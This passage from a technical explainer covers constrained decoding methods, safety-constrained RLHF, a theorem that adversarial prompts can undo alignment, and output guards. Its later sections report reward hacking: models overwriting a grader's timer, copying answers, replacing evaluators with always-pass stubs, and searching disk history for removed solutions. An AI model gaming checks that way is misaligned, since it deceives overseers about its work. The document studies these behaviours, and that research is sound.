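The next digit has probability 1/2 × (1/8) / (1/16) = 1, and so do the remaining three, so 00000 comes out with probability 1/17. The first digit is 1 with probability 16/17, and the 16 strings that follow are equally likely, so each also has probability 1/17. The correction works for texts of any length because each step divides by the h that the previous step multiplied by. Only the first and last values of h remain, and the whole text's probability is divided by the acceptable mass.

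Masking amounts to treating h as equal for all allowed tokens. Alpay and Senturk prove that a masked step is correct exactly when this is true. They also limit the error when it isn't, using the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL, a standard measure of how far one distribution q is from another distribution p:

KL(q, p) = Σ q(x) × log( q(x) / p(x) ).

The KL divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical. At a single step, the KL divergence from the masked distribution to the corrected one is at most the logarithm of the ratio of the largest h to the smallest. For the first of the five digits, this upper bound is log 16, or 2.77, and the actual value is 0.75.

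Calculating h exactly is infeasible for a language model because it requires adding up the probabilities of all acceptable continuations, and there are too many to go through one by one. There is no general way to group them, because the model's next-token distribution can depend on every earlier token.

For simpler models, a program can calculate h exactly. In a *hidden Markov model*, the next token depends only on which of a limited number of hidden states the model is in. If the checker is a *finite automaton*, h depends only on the model's state, the checker's state and the number of tokens left. With 1,000 hidden states, 50 checker states and at most 200 tokens, that makes 10 million values, which a program can calculate backwards from the case where no tokens are left. Systems such as GeLaTo and Ctrl-G train a hidden Markov model to imitate the language model, then use the imitation's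 h to correct the language model's probabilities. The result is only as accurate as the imitation. A finite automaton also can't keep track of brackets nested to any depth. Özgü and colleagues point out that these systems therefore can't directly handle grammars such as that of SQL, a language for querying databases.

### When the required format is unlikely

Before it writes the answer to a maths problem, a model usually begins with a sentence such as "Let's solve this step by step". If the schema requires an opening brace instead, nearly all of the probability is on forbidden tokens. Reddy and colleagues measure how far a masked step moves from the model's original next-token distribution. Every allowed token's probability grows by the factor 1/α, so the KL is

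log(1/α).

The KL divergence at each token is 0.7 nats if the model puts 50 per cent of its probability on allowed tokens, 4.6 if it puts 1 per cent there, and 6.9 if it puts 0.1 per cent there. The KL divergence for the whole text is the sum of these amounts, averaged over the texts generated under the rule.

This figure measures the distance from the unconstrained model, and part of that distance is unavoidable. Of all distributions over acceptable texts, the conditional target is the closest to the original model. Its KL is the logarithm of one divided by the total probability the original model gives to acceptable texts. In the five-bit example, this is 0.63, while the KL for masking is 1.39. Masking changes each step as little as possible, but together the steps change the distribution more than necessary.

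A low α can also do harm that correcting the probabilities would not repair. Suppose every valid reply has to begin with the same field name. Every reply in the conditional target also begins with it, so masking that part causes no error relative to the target. But the target then contains whatever the model produces directly after the field name, without any working. In one of Reddy and colleagues' examples, which asks for x if 3(2x − 1) = 81, masking led to the answer 27, the value of the expression in brackets, instead of 14. Rejection sampling would be just as likely to go wrong here, since it also keeps only replies that answer straight away.

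Reddy and colleagues measured the effect by testing six models, each with between 1 and 14 billion weights, on the mathematics benchmark MATH500. Describing the required format in the prompt lowered accuracy by at most 5.2 percentage points. Masking then lowered it by a further 9 to 28 points. One 7-billion-weight model's accuracy fell from 71.2 to 43.6 per cent. They conclude that rescaling at a low α is the main cause. However, masking also removes any working that doesn't fit the schema, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

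### Getting closer to the conditional target

Rejection sampling samples from exactly the target distribution but may need too many draws. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025), only 2 of the 500 test files a model generated for the database program SQLite fitted the grammar. Most other methods therefore start from masking, which makes every draw valid, and then correct the probabilities.

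ASAp, from 2024, learns h from its own samples. At first it assumes that h is 1 for every text the parser hasn't ruled out. Whenever a sample meets forbidden tokens, ASAp subtracts their probability from its estimates for all the earlier steps. In the five-bit example, after visiting 00000 once, it has found that half the probability is forbidden at each of four steps. It lowers its estimate of h after 0 to 1/16 and draws the next string from the exact target. In a realistic grammar, each sample explores only one of a vast number of paths, and ASAp can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge. For the SQLite files, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues found that 100 samples from ASAp were further from the target than samples from plain masking.

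AdapTrack keeps the same kind of estimates but can also take back tokens it has already written. After every new token, it updates h for the earlier steps and randomly keeps or rejects each earlier choice. In the PyTorch example, finding that "rank" is forbidden lowers the correct probability of "matrix" from 60.46 to 0.55 per cent. AdapTrack therefore keeps "matrix" only 0.9 per cent of the time, and otherwise goes back and draws a different first token.

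The five-bit example shows that these small decisions together produce the correct probability. After a first 0, the program updates its estimate four times, keeping the 0 with probabilities 2/3, 3/5, 5/9 and 9/17. The product is 2/17. Half of all strings start with 0, so 00000 comes out with probability 1/2 × 2/17 = 1/17. Li and colleagues prove more generally that the texts AdapTrack has explored keep the same relative probabilities as in the original model.

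In one experiment, models had to complete the names of functions from an old version of TensorFlow, another programming library. The new version had moved these functions to longer names. The model DeepSeek Coder got 6 per cent right without a mask, 11 per cent with masking and 51 per cent with AdapTrack. This task suits backtracking unusually well, because about 63 per cent of the time DeepSeek Coder's first choice was the old name, which the new version rejects. AdapTrack beat masking by 11 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model, on 1,000 code files from the website GitHub, and by 0.6 to 5 points on HumanEval, a benchmark of general programming tasks.

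Özgü and colleagues estimate h in advance with a method called SHIM. For each grammar, they sample 1,000 texts from the unconstrained model and run the parser on them. For every token, they record the parser's state and whether the finished text was valid. They then train a small statistical model to predict validity from the parser's state and the next token, and use its prediction in place of h. For the five-bit grammar, about 500 of the samples would start with 0 and about 31 of those would be valid, which gives an estimate close to 1/16.

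They tested this on 14 grammars for short logical formulas. The table shows the average KL from the conditional target to each method's distribution and the average time per text.

| Method | Average KL | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.165 | 3.0 |
| ASAp, up to 100 samples | 0.351 | 16.6 |
| SHIM with a small neural network | 0.035 | 3.6 |
| SHIM with logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.5 |

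The simpler version of SHIM was even faster than masking, probably because it avoided openings that lead to long forced endings. The results on database queries were less clear. Özgü and colleagues tried only four, and masking was still the best method for one of them. SHIM also needs valid examples to learn from. At the rate the unconstrained model produced them for the SQLite files, 1,000 samples would contain about four. The estimate of h also stays approximate however many samples there are, because the parser's state leaves out everything about a text that the grammar ignores.

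Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues use a Markov chain sampler instead, which doesn't need h at all. It starts with a masked text. At each step, it picks a position at random, keeps everything before it and generates the rest again with masking. It then accepts or refuses the new text by an extended version of the Metropolis rule, which corrects for the fact that masking proposes some texts too often. In the simplest version, the sampler regenerates the whole text every time, and accepts a proposed text y in place of the current text x with probability

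min( 1, p(y) q(x) / (p(x) q(y)) ),

where p is the model's own probability and q the masked one. In the five-bit example, all valid strings have the same p, but q is 1/2 for 00000 and 1/32 for the others. A move to 00000 from any other string therefore succeeds only one time in 16, while a move away from it always succeeds. The probability of 00000 falls from 50 per cent to 27 per cent after one step, and is within 0.03 percentage points of 1/17 after ten.

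Every text in the chain is valid, and Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues prove that the chain's distribution gets steadily closer to the conditional target. In their experiments, ten steps reduced the measured KL to between a half and a fifth of its value under masking. Their measure contains an unknown constant, so it can rank the methods but doesn't give the true ratio. They also used the SQLite files to search for bugs. Files from their best sampler exercised 33.7 per cent of the branches in SQLite's code, compared with 28.3 per cent for files from masking. They tested only one language model and two programs.

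*Sequential Monte Carlo* generates several texts at once. Whenever the parser removes part of a text's probability, the program multiplies that text's weight by α. Occasionally it copies texts with high weights and drops those with low ones. Of 1,000 five-bit strings, about 500 start with 0, and four forced steps reduce each one's weight to 1/16. The other 500 keep their full weight, so the strings starting with 0 count as about 31 out of 531, or 1/17. With only a few texts, the result is less accurate because a good branch may be dropped by chance.

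Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026), in *GrammarRL*, tried this with ten texts at a time and a model with 1 billion weights. In a task that involved finding names of people and places in news articles, the score rose from 0.43 with masking to 0.58. In translation from English into glosses (written words that stand for signs in a sign language), it fell from 0.34 to 0.24. Their version also weighted texts by how faithful they were to the source, so these scores don't show how closely it matched the conditional target.

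### Changing the target

If the required format leads to bad answers, changing what the model does within the format is more useful. Reddy and colleagues first let the model write a draft without constraints, then add the draft to the prompt and have the model generate the final answer with masking. After a draft that ends with "x = 14", the field name and the number 14 are both likely, so the mask has much less probability to remove. The final answer is always valid, but its distribution differs from the original conditional target.

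On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, drafting raised the accuracy of a model with 1 billion weights from 15 to 39 per cent, and of a model with 14 billion weights from 86 to 95 per cent. On MATH500, the model that had dropped to 43.6 per cent with masking recovered to 52.8 per cent with drafting, still far below the 71.4 per cent it reached with no required format.

Tuccio and colleagues instead train the model to work within one particular grammar. During training, the model generates several masked texts for each input, and a frozen copy of the original model scores them without the mask, so no one has to supply correct answers. The score combines how probable the text is, given the input, with how well the copy could reconstruct the input from the text. The second part penalises outputs so general that they would fit almost any input. Training then makes the texts with above-average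 scores more likely.

This improved on masking by an average of 9.8 points across three tasks and three model sizes. The smallest model's score for translation into glosses rose from 0.34 to 0.57. Both parts of the score were necessary. With the reconstruction part alone, the largest model's score for finding names fell from 0.75 to 0.60, while the combination raised it to 0.79. But a search that kept the three most probable partial texts reached 0.86 on the same task without any training.

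All of these methods produce only valid texts, apart from the exceptions that apply to masking in general. They differ in what they do to the probabilities and in what they cost:

| Method | Relation to the conditional target | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | Exact | 1 / acceptable mass draws per text |
| ASAp | Exact in the limit, but can get worse on the way | Up to 20 times as slow as masking |
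| Backtracking | Exact among the texts explored | 20 to 60 per cent more calls to the model than masking |
| SHIM | Approximate | Up to 1.25 times masking's running time, plus 1,000 samples per grammar |
| Markov chain | Steadily closer with each step | Up to one more text per step |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | Closer with more parallel texts | One generation for each parallel text |
| Drafting | Different target | One extra free text |
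| Training under the grammar | Different target | No extra cost per text, but new training for each grammar |

### Rules beyond syntax

The grammars described so far can ensure that every bracket closes, but they can't ensure that a program uses only variables that exist, because that depends on what the program declared earlier. Li, Rahili and Zhao built a parser that tracks these declarations for sLua, a simplified version of the programming language Lua. If a program has declared `name` as text and `age` as a number, the parser allows `name` but not `age` where the next item has to be text.

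sLua's grammar is divided into small grammars with gaps, such as one for expressions that must produce text. When the parser reaches such an expression, it fills the gaps with the variables and functions available at that point. If several constructions could come next, a separate parser follows each one, and those that the next piece of the program rules out are dropped. Running many parsers takes time, so sLua requires programmers to state a variable's type before its value, which settles most cases early.

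The result is a program without undeclared variables or type errors, but it could still crash or run forever. No procedure can determine for every program whether it will stop. Li, Rahili and Zhao therefore restricted the language further and carefully designed the functions that a program may call. They prove that the programs run without errors under these conditions, and they used the method to generate new rules for a video game while it was running.

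SEM-CTRL, another system from 2025, can express a wider range of rules. It uses *answer set grammars*, which attach logical conditions to the rules of a grammar, and searches among the texts that satisfy them. For instance, a grammar for robot instructions might allow "put block A on block B", and a condition could require that nothing is on top of block B. To apply the condition, the program needs a description of where all the blocks are and how each instruction moves them. If the description leaves out a block, the system can produce an impossible plan that passes every check.

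Someone therefore has to write down the relevant facts, how they change, and the rule itself in a form that a program can evaluate. For masking, the program also has to decide after every token whether an acceptable ending still exists, which can be much harder than checking a finished text. Anyone with a dictionary can check a finished crossword, but finding out whether a half-filled one has a solution may take a long search. If the program wrongly assumes that an acceptable ending exists, the text can reach a dead end, and if it wrongly assumes that none exists, it forbids an acceptable text.

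Sequential Monte Carlo can use a rule that is too slow to check for every possible token, because it only has to evaluate the texts it is generating and can weight them by the result. Tuccio and colleagues weighted texts by whether the names in them appeared in the source. But this method also requires a program that can judge the text, and there is no such program for the rule against helping someone make a bomb.

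## Can training confine a model to acceptable outputs?

People can often recognise violations of a rule that no program can check, and developers use these judgements to train their models. Training changes a model's weights, so it can affect the replies to every prompt. It can make unacceptable replies much rarer, but how rare they become depends heavily on the prompt.

### Reward and divergence

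According to Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, the predominant method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). The developer first trains the model on examples of good replies, which produces the *reference model*. People then compare pairs of replies to the same prompt, and the developer trains a second network, the *reward model*, to predict which reply they prefer. It gives each reply y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). The predicted probability that people prefer reply A to reply B is

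1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

People should choose reply A over reply B 73 per cent of the time if A scores 1 point higher, and 99.3 per cent of the time if it scores 5 points higher. In the last stage, a program draws replies from the model, scores them, and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely.

Maximising the score alone tends to make the replies worse, because the reward model is imperfect and training can exploit its errors. The objective therefore includes a penalty:

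maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β × KL(π, π_ref),

where π is the distribution of the model in training, π_ref that of the reference model, and β a coefficient that the developer sets. The penalties in constrained optimisation grew with the violation of a rule, but this one grows with the distance from the reference model. The rule itself enters through the reward. An unacceptable reply scores lower than an acceptable one, but only by a finite amount, so the rule is a soft constraint.

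We can work out the best possible result of this training for a single prompt. Written as a sum over all replies, the objective is

Σ π(y) × [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ].

Now define a new distribution,

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective gives

β log Z − β × KL(π, π*).

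The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL is zero only when π equals π*. The ideal solution is therefore π*, the reference model with each reply's probability multiplied by e^(r/β) and then rescaled.

Suppose that all acceptable replies to a prompt have the same reward, and all unacceptable replies have a reward lower by a gap g. Training then changes the odds of an unacceptable reply as follows:

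odds after = odds before × e^(−g/β).

The acceptable replies keep their relative frequencies, as in the conditional target, and an infinite gap would reproduce that target exactly. Any finite gap leaves the factor above zero, so every unacceptable reply the reference model could produce remains possible.

### The same training on two prompts

Suppose the gap is 10β, which divides the odds of an unacceptable reply by about 22,000. The reference model replies unacceptably 1 per cent of the time to prompt A, an ordinary question, and 99.9 per cent of the time to prompt B.

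| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable before training | 1% | 99.9% |
| After training with a gap of 10β | about 5 in 10 million | about 4% |
| After training with a gap of 20β | about 2 in 100 billion | about 2 in a million |

For prompt B, the odds start at 999 to 1. Dividing them by 22,000 gives 0.045 to 1, or a probability of 4.3 per cent. Prompt B would need a gap of 21.5β to be as safe as prompt A is at 10β.

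The divergence penalty explains the difference. The conditional target's KL divergence from the reference model is log(1/0.99), or about 0.01, on prompt A and log(1/0.001), or about 6.9, on prompt B. The penalty is β times this divergence, so the penalty for reaching the target is almost 700 times as large on prompt B.

A violation rate averaged over many prompts can hide this. If one prompt in 10,000 is like B and the rest are like A, the average violation probability is about 5 in a million, and nine in ten violations come from the rare prompts. A user looking for violations can also send prompt B every time.

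The developer could lower β, since halving it turns a gap of 10β into one of 20β, but this amplifies the reward model's mistakes as much as its correct judgements. If β is 0.1, a gap of 10β is 1 point of reward, and people choose the higher-scoring of two replies 1 point apart 73 per cent of the time. If the reward model wrongly scores a dangerous reply 1 point too high, the ideal solution makes that reply 22,000 times as likely relative to the others.

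Real training also doesn't reach the ideal solution for every prompt. It covers only a sample of prompts, and one set of weights has to serve all of them. It also uses replies that the model itself produces. If the probability of a violation is 5 in 10 million, the developer would have to draw about two million replies to prompt A to see one. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes a training method that draws low-reward replies more often than the model would produce them. Rare failures then affect the weights more, but they still have to be sampled first.

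### A separate constraint on harm

A single reward has to balance helpfulness against harm. When a user asks for criminal advice, a detailed answer may be more helpful and a refusal less harmful, so people who can give only one ranking have to make that trade-off themselves. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that collects separate rankings for helpfulness and harm, and treats harm as a constraint.

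Crowdworkers checked each reply against 14 categories of harm, such as violence, fraud and privacy violations, and labelled it safe or unsafe. They then ranked the replies twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings, and a *cost model* on the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. The cost model gives each reply a numerical score, and the labels fix the zero point so that a positive score means the reply is unsafe.

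But the cost model only approximates people's judgements. It correctly classified 95.6 per cent of test replies as safe or unsafe in the first of three training rounds, and about 85 per cent in the other two. The crowdworkers agreed with one another on safety only 66.5 per cent of the time.

Dai and colleagues wanted every reply to every prompt to have a cost of at most zero. Because reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to guarantee that, they limited the average instead:

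maximise E[ r(x, y) ] subject to E[ c(x, y) ] + d ≤ 0,

where c is the cost and d a safety margin. This is the kind of limit that a constrained Markov decision process uses. The program enforces it with a multiplier λ, as in an augmented Lagrangian. Each reply counts for (reward − λ × cost) / (1 + λ), so at λ = 1 the two matter equally, and at λ = 9 the cost has 90 per cent of the weight. After each step, the program updates λ by the rule

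ln λ_new = ln λ + η × λ × J,

where J is a running average of the cost, plus d, and η sets the speed. The first round started with λ = 1 and η = 0.01. If J is 5, meaning that the replies are too harmful on average, λ rises to 1.051. If J is −5, it falls to 0.951, and training concentrates more on helpfulness. The logarithm keeps λ above zero.

Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a model with 7 billion weights that often answered harmful requests. From the second round of training on, they looked for prompts that still led to harmful replies and added them to the training data. According to crowdworkers, the share of harmful replies on the evaluation set fell from 53.08 per cent to 2.45 per cent, and the replies also became more helpful.

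The researchers also ran the same training with a fixed penalty on the cost, using seven weights between 0.01 and 100. The highest and lowest weights improved results on one goal but worsened them on the other, and the two moderate weights, 1 and 2, still did worse than the adjustable multiplier. These results show that the constraint helped, but the 2.45 per cent was measured on prompts that the researchers assembled themselves. Some of these prompts came from the same searches for harmful prompts as the training data, and each test consisted of a single question and reply.

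### When safe replies pay for unsafe ones

When a safety constraint applies to a model's average cost, an extremely cautious reply to one user can offset a harmful reply to another. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this *safety compensation* and gives the example of a model that answers two prompts, one with a cost of −10 and the other with a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the model satisfies the constraint, although its second reply is unsafe.

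The same researchers also observed this during training. They started with a model whose average cost was below the limit, although nearly half of its replies were unsafe. Further training under the average constraint didn't make it any safer, because the model already met that constraint.

The alternative replaces the cost with max(c, 0), which ignores how far below the border a safe reply is. In the example, the costs become 0 and 5 and the average 2.5, so the safe reply no longer compensates for the unsafe one. Each training step uses only the reward for safe replies, and the reward minus λ times the cost for unsafe ones. This reduced the number of unsafe replies, which the average constraint had failed to do.

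The average of max(c, 0) is zero only if the model never produces an unsafe reply. The softmax gives every possible reply some probability, so the constraint can never hold exactly, and a multiplier that rises with every violation would keep rising. Peng and colleagues therefore aim for safety on "nearly all prompts". They also use one multiplier for the whole data set. Giving each prompt its own would be more precise, but there are far too many possible prompts.

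Other methods also constrain the average but try to meet that constraint differently. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes SafeDPO, which replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning on existing examples. The paper's own method leaves the weights unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates a reply.

### More confidence in the average

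A developer can only estimate the average cost from a sample, and the estimate may be too low. Chittepu and colleagues therefore add a test after training. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets some of the prompts aside, trains the model on the rest, and then has it answer the prompts it set aside. The model passes if

average cost + t × s / √m ≤ τ,

where s is the standard deviation of the costs, m the number of test prompts, τ the limit, and t a number that depends on the chosen level of confidence. If the model fails, the program returns no model at all. The training uses a stricter limit than the test, so that the model is likely to pass.

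Suppose that τ is 0, the average cost is −0.2 and the standard deviation is 5. At 90 per cent confidence, t is about 1.3. With 100 test prompts, the left side is 0.44, so the model fails, but with 4,000 it is −0.10, so the same model passes.

Chittepu and colleagues prove that, at this setting, the program has at most a 10 per cent chance of returning a model whose average cost exceeds the limit. This never happened in 30 trials with a small model. If the true rate were 10 per cent, the chance of no failures in 30 trials would be about 4 per cent, so the result supports the guarantee. In another experiment, they tested five limits, from 0 down to −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, but they ran each case only once.

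The guarantee still concerns the average cost. If half of a model's replies have a cost of −10 and the other half have a cost of 5, the standard deviation is 7.5. With 4,000 test prompts, the left side is about −2.35, so the model passes easily although half of its replies are unsafe. The proof also assumes that users send the same kinds of prompts as in the test. Chittepu and colleagues point out that this assumption can fail, for instance when people reword requests to avoid detection. The learned cost model supplies the costs, so the test doesn't count any harm that the cost model overlooks.

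### Limiting the worst cases

Other successors constrain the tail of the cost distribution instead of its average. A common measure is the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average cost of the worst cases. Suppose 90 of 100 replies have a cost of −3 and the other 10 have a cost of 20. The average is −0.7, but the CVaR for the worst 10 per cent is 20. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version of RLHF that maximises the average reward of the worst replies instead of all replies.

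This uses data inefficiently. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* notes that a simple implementation discards every sample outside the tail. Learning from 1,000 replies in the worst 1 per cent would require generating about 100,000.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RAD, a method that compares the whole distribution of the trained model's costs with the reference model's. RAD sorts the costs of each model's replies and compares them rank by rank, from lowest to highest. Ideally, the trained model has the lower cost at every rank, which makes it less likely to exceed any given cost. RAD can also give the highest-cost ranks more weight, and if it counts only those, it limits the CVaR.

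In its basic form, the constraint requires the improvements, averaged over all ranks, to reach a set amount. Ranks that get worse count as zero. If half of the ranks improve by 20 and the other half get worse by 5, the average is counted as 10, which satisfies a required amount of 10. The guarantee of lower risk therefore holds only if no rank gets worse, which Chittepu and colleagues say is typically close to true by the end of training.

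They trained a model with 3 billion weights and had the cost model judge its replies to test prompts:

| Training | Replies judged safe |
|---|---|
| Reference model | 55% |
| Safe RLHF, average cost limited to −10 | 93% |
| RAD, all ranks weighted equally | 92% |
| RAD, weight on a single rank | 88% |
| RAD, worst ranks only (CVaR) | 97% |
| RAD, weight rising towards the worst ranks (four versions) | 94–96% |

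Five of the seven versions did better than Safe RLHF and two did worse. The cost model that scored the replies had also guided the training, so the results are not fully independent.

A separate test used HarmBench, a collection of requests designed to provoke harmful replies, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the judge. It rated the CVaR version's reply less harmful than Safe RLHF's for 28.6 per cent of the requests, more harmful for 24.9 per cent, and the rest as ties. The share of wins varied by several percentage points between training runs, so this is weak evidence of an advantage on difficult requests.

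Even a limit on the tail doesn't ensure acceptable replies to every prompt, because RAD pools the replies to all prompts. If replies to one prompt in 100 always have a cost of 5 and all other replies have a cost of −10, the worst 10 per cent of replies have an average cost of −8.5. The model would meet a CVaR limit of zero despite failing on that one prompt every time.

Training also cannot always control the tail. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) examines this in simulated robots rather than language models, with 38 training runs and four types of constraint on navigation tasks with many hazards. Training controlled the tail only where a policy could reliably succeed while staying safe. In the navigation tasks, safe attempts either achieved little or were too rare. A language model is in a similar position when it has no harmless and useful reply to a prompt.

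### Can a prompt always undo the training?

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, training can't make a model safe against every prompt if it leaves an unwanted behaviour with any probability above zero. The paper's framework, *Behavior Expectation Bounds*, scores every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on a behaviour such as politeness. A model's score after a given prompt is the average score of the next sentence it produces.

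The framework treats the model as a mixture of two distributions over texts:

P = w × P_bad + (1 − w) × P_good.

The weight w of the badly behaved part may be tiny, but not zero. Such a division is always possible in principle, because the training data come from many sources and one can sort these into two groups. The proof requires two further properties:

- The bad part has to stay bad. After any prompt whatsoever, its average score is at most γ, a number below zero.
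- The two parts have to be *distinguishable*. However long a text drawn from the bad part already is, the KL from the bad part to the good part for the next sentence exceeds some fixed number b on average. (Wolf and colleagues write β for b and α for w.)

A prompt changes the weights of the two parts, much as evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses. Since b is fixed, the possible effect adds up from sentence to sentence and has no upper limit. Wolf and colleagues conclude that for any ε above zero there is a prompt after which the whole model's average score is below γ + ε. Its length in sentences is at most about

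(1/b) × ( log(1/w) + log(1/ε) + log 4 ).

If w is e^−20 (about one in 500 million), b is 10 and ε is 0.1, the bound is 2.4, so three sentences are enough. The bound depends on the weight w only through its logarithm. If training divided the weight by another 22,000, as a reward gap of 10β might, and changed nothing else, the bound would rise by only one sentence.

Other precautions also raise the bound without removing it. If the developer places fixed instructions before every conversation, the user's prompt has to grow in proportion to their length. In a conversation, the model's good replies strengthen the good part, so the user needs more text than with a single prompt. Drawing n replies and choosing the best adds log(n)/b sentences to the required prompt, or 0.7 of a sentence for 1,000 replies at b = 10.

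The ideal solution of RLHF leads to a similar conclusion without the mixture. Training with a reward gap of 10β divides the odds of an unacceptable reply by 22,000 on every prompt. If the reference model has only a one-in-a-billion chance of giving an acceptable reply to some prompt, the trained model's odds of an unacceptable reply are still about 45,000 to 1. A finite gap is therefore effective only on prompts where the reference model gives acceptable replies enough probability. Whether any prompts fall below that level for a given model and rule is an empirical question.

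### Do real models fit the assumptions?

Wolf and colleagues tested their theory on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat. Nobody knows how to extract the badly behaved part of a model, so they trained a copy to behave badly and used it as a stand-in. They studied two behaviours, disagreeableness and opposition to immigration. Their experiments suggest values between 5 and 20 for b, and between 18 and 30 for log(1/w), which puts w between about one in 66 million and one in 10 trillion.

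As the theory predicts, the chat model became more like the badly behaved copy as prompts grew longer. The change took about three sentences, close to the number that the estimated values imply. However, the unmodified chat model represented the good part in one experiment and the whole mixture in another, and it can't be exactly both. The agreement shows that the predicted behavior can occur in a real model, but it doesn't confirm that the model is such a mixture.

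The requirement that the bad part stay bad after every prompt is also very strong, and no finite set of experiments could establish it. Distinguishability is easier to doubt. If each further sentence adds less than the one before, the formula for the prompt's length no longer applies, although Wolf and colleagues extend their result to some of these cases. A real model can also read only a limited amount of text at once. With b = 0.001, the bound in the example would be about 24,000 sentences, which might not fit.

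The theorem covers only the next sentence, and it assumes that every sentence has a correct score. It also shows only that a suitable prompt exists, not how often ordinary users will send one. So the violation probability over everyday prompts may be extremely low even in a model to which the theorem applies.

Wolf and colleagues' estimate of b was about five times higher for the chat model than for the same model before RLHF. They conjecture that RLHF may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to distinguish, two changes that have opposite effects on the length of the prompt needed to elicit it. They tested only two behaviours.

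Millière (2023), in *The Alignment Problem in Context*, gives a different reason to expect the weakness to persist. Language models can learn a task from the prompt alone. For example, after a few English sentences with French translations, a model translates the next sentence, although its weights haven't changed. Millière argues that the vulnerability to harmful prompts has close technical ties to this ability, and that developers therefore can't easily remove the vulnerability without making the model much less useful.

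That argument is plausible for a model whose behaviour depends entirely on its prompt and weights, but it doesn't show that every rule can be broken. For rules that a parser can check, masking makes w zero, so the theorem doesn't apply. The theorem also doesn't cover a system that can withhold a reply. Choosing the best of n replies always returns one of them, even if all are unacceptable, but a separate program could block all n if it could recognise that they were unacceptable.

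## Can acceptable output be defined and recognised by a program?

A *guard* is a program that reads a finished output and either passes or blocks it. Training only makes unacceptable outputs rarer, but a guard that recognised all of them could stop them all. Whoever builds a guard has to write a test that a program can run, and that test may not match its purpose.

### Passing the test without doing the task

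*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers whose evolutionary algorithms surprised them. One concerns GenProg, which repairs faulty programs by altering them at random and favouring the versions that pass the most tests. Researchers gave it a program that sometimes failed to sort a list of numbers, and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, and this program passed the tests because an empty list has no numbers out of order.

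In other experiments, a program scored well if its output was close to the correct answers, which the researchers had stored in text files. One candidate program deleted the files, and because of how scoring worked, every candidate then got a perfect score.

The sorting test is easy to repair. A program can check that the output is in order and that it contains exactly the same numbers as the input, and these two conditions define sorting completely. For most goals, though, nobody can be sure that the list of conditions is complete. When physicists used an evolutionary algorithm to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, it put all the atoms at the same point in space. After the physicists corrected their energy model, the next run produced an arrangement that violated a different physical law.

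A flaw in a test matters more when a search uses the test to select candidates. Suppose a test passes one in every 10,000 bad candidates, but only one candidate in a million is a real solution. Then about 99 per cent of the candidates that pass are bad, even though the test classifies 99.99 per cent of all candidates correctly.

Language models also find such flaws. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes cases from programming tests. One task was to speed up a kernel, a small program that typically runs on a graphics chip. In 6 of 24 runs, METR found cheating, such as overwriting the grader's timer or copying the grader's answer. In another task, a model replaced the function that evaluated its programs with one that always reported success, so its measured accuracy was 100 per cent.

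The frequency of reward hacking varies widely between models and tests. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports rates from 0 per cent for two of Anthropic's Claude models to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR's estimate of the model's abilities therefore depended heavily on how it treated the runs in which it detected cheating.

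Researchers can measure cheating without interpreting a model's behaviour by setting tasks that have no honest solution. In the coding tasks of *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), four tests agree with the written specification and one contradicts it, so a program that passes all five must violate the specification. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) uses the same idea and finds that leading models frequently cheat, and that stronger models generally cheat more often.

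Coding models may look for an existing solution to copy even after it has been removed. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave models 20 difficult tasks from large software projects, after deleting every later version of the code and blocking the network. Nearly every model still searched for the solution instead of working it out, first in the project's history, then in its raw storage, and finally across the whole disk. Gui attributes this to training environments where the answer was available. The tasks were chosen to be hard enough to provoke this searching, so the results don't show how often it happens in ordinary use.

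It can also be hard to say which attempts are cheating, because the same command can be acceptable or unacceptable depending on its purpose. Gui's most serious category includes commands that list installed packages, since a newer copy of the source code might be among them. But listing packages is also ordinary debugging, and one of the tasks was to repair a build script that failed to link a library.

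### Rules that no program can decide

Even if every text were definitely either permitted or forbidden, a perfect guard might still be impossible. The preliminary technical report *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) establishes when one exists.

Their guard takes the prompt and the output, and always either passes or blocks the output. It is *sound* if it blocks every forbidden output, *permissive* if it passes every permitted one, and *exact* if it does both. Soundness alone is trivial to achieve by blocking everything, and permissiveness alone by passing everything. The *policy* is the set of forbidden texts. It is *decidable* if some algorithm can determine, in finite time, whether any given text is forbidden.

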